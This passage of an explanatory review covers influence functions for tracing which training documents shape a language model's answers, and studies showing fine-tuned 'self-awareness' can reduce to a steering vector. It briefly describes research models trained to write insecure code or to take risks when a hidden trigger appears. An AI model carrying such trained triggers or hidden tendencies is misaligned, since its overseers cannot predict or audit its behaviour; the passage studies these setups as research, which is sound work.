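where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, and $L$ is the loss on the document. The two gradients show whether learning the document would move the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. The matrix $H$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists each change. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

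Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They noticed that the documents with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" mentioned the office before the name. To test this with invented facts, they measured how much various made-up training sentences influenced the model's probability of completing "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff".

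Reworded sentences had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and removing the words about the presidency made no further difference, so the small remaining influence came from the name itself, not from the fact about him. Translation showed the same pattern. In one example, English text followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. Reversing the order reduced this to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

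These results are also evidence for the reversal curse, obtained with a different method and without fine-tuning on the invented facts. But influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to a model that has already been trained, and Grosse and colleagues stress that models might still learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes that the method does not capture. They also analysed only some of the model's parameters and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

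In principle, influence functions could distinguish recall from inference. If the most influential documents state the conclusion, the model probably recalled it. If each document states one premise, the model may have combined them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) show why relying on this test is risky. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mentioned both items, such as Paris and France, in a fact the first model had learned. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one of the items, unless that item was too common.

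For 261 facts, the first model was right and the second was wrong, so learning those facts depended on the removed sentences. Yet among the ten most influential sentences for each of these facts, an average of 19% mentioned both items and 66% mentioned only one. A researcher who saw mostly sentences about one item might conclude that the model had inferred the fact, even though the training data included sentences linking the two items and the model needed the removed text.

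The reported accuracy implies that the first model was correct on about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and that the retrained model was still correct on about 400 of those. The retrained model may have guessed common answers, used related facts or learned from sentences that the filter missed. So a fact's presence in the training text doesn't prove that the model learned it there.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and changes in parameters not always producing matching changes in behaviour. Retraining is a more direct test where it is affordable, and *Tell, don't show* (2023) uses it to compare models trained with and without certain documents. Influence functions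 are most useful for large pretrained models that are too expensive to retrain, but their estimates are also hardest to check for those models.

### Simple changes that look like reasoning

Even when retraining shows that the documents mattered, what the model learned from them may be simpler than it appears. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks from earlier studies. In one, the model learned to choose risky options that were not labelled as risky. When asked afterwards, it described itself as risk-seeking, which looks like something it inferred from many examples of its own choices.

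Wang, Engels and colleagues used LoRA on a single layer and found that it shifted the model's internal states in almost the same direction for every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. LoRA had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model towards a concept. For a model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Training a steering vector directly, without LoRA, produced the same generalization.

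A model with such a vector can call itself risk-seeking without examining its past choices, because the vector makes risk more prominent both when the model chooses and when it describes itself. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found a similar result in models trained to write insecure code. Models trained with LoRA described themselves accurately in 85% of replies, and those with a single directly trained vector did so in 87%. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced accurate self-descriptions in at most 22% of replies. This suggests that each model learned a separate tendency rather than a general ability to describe itself.

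In the hidden-city and hidden-function tasks, by contrast, the directly trained vector was added only at the code name, such as "City 50337". It made the model treat the code name somewhat like the real city, so the model could use what it already knew to answer questions about the country or the food. No training document named the city, so training still had to find a vector that fitted many distances. Whether this counts as reasoning depends on the definition, but the model needs no step-by-step deduction when it answers.

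The learned vectors are also hard to interpret. In the function task, they had little in common with the difference between the model's states for the code name and for the real function, and they varied between seeds. The study covers one model and a few tasks, and for each task it highlights the layer that worked best. In another task, the model had to report that a trigger made it take risks. Neither LoRA nor steering vectors generalized there, so this task cannot show whether a vector would be enough.

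A simple vector is a less plausible explanation when a model chains many unrelated facts, because a constant push towards "green" cannot give the right colour for every lighthouse. Experimenters who want to claim more than a constant push should therefore ask questions with different answers. For the risk task, they could ask the model which option it avoids as well as which it prefers. A model that answers "risk" both times has probably learned to favour the word or concept rather than to describe its own choices. Experimenters could also train a steering vector on the same data and test it on the same questions. If the vector does as well as the fine-tuned model, the model's score alone is not evidence of anything more complex.
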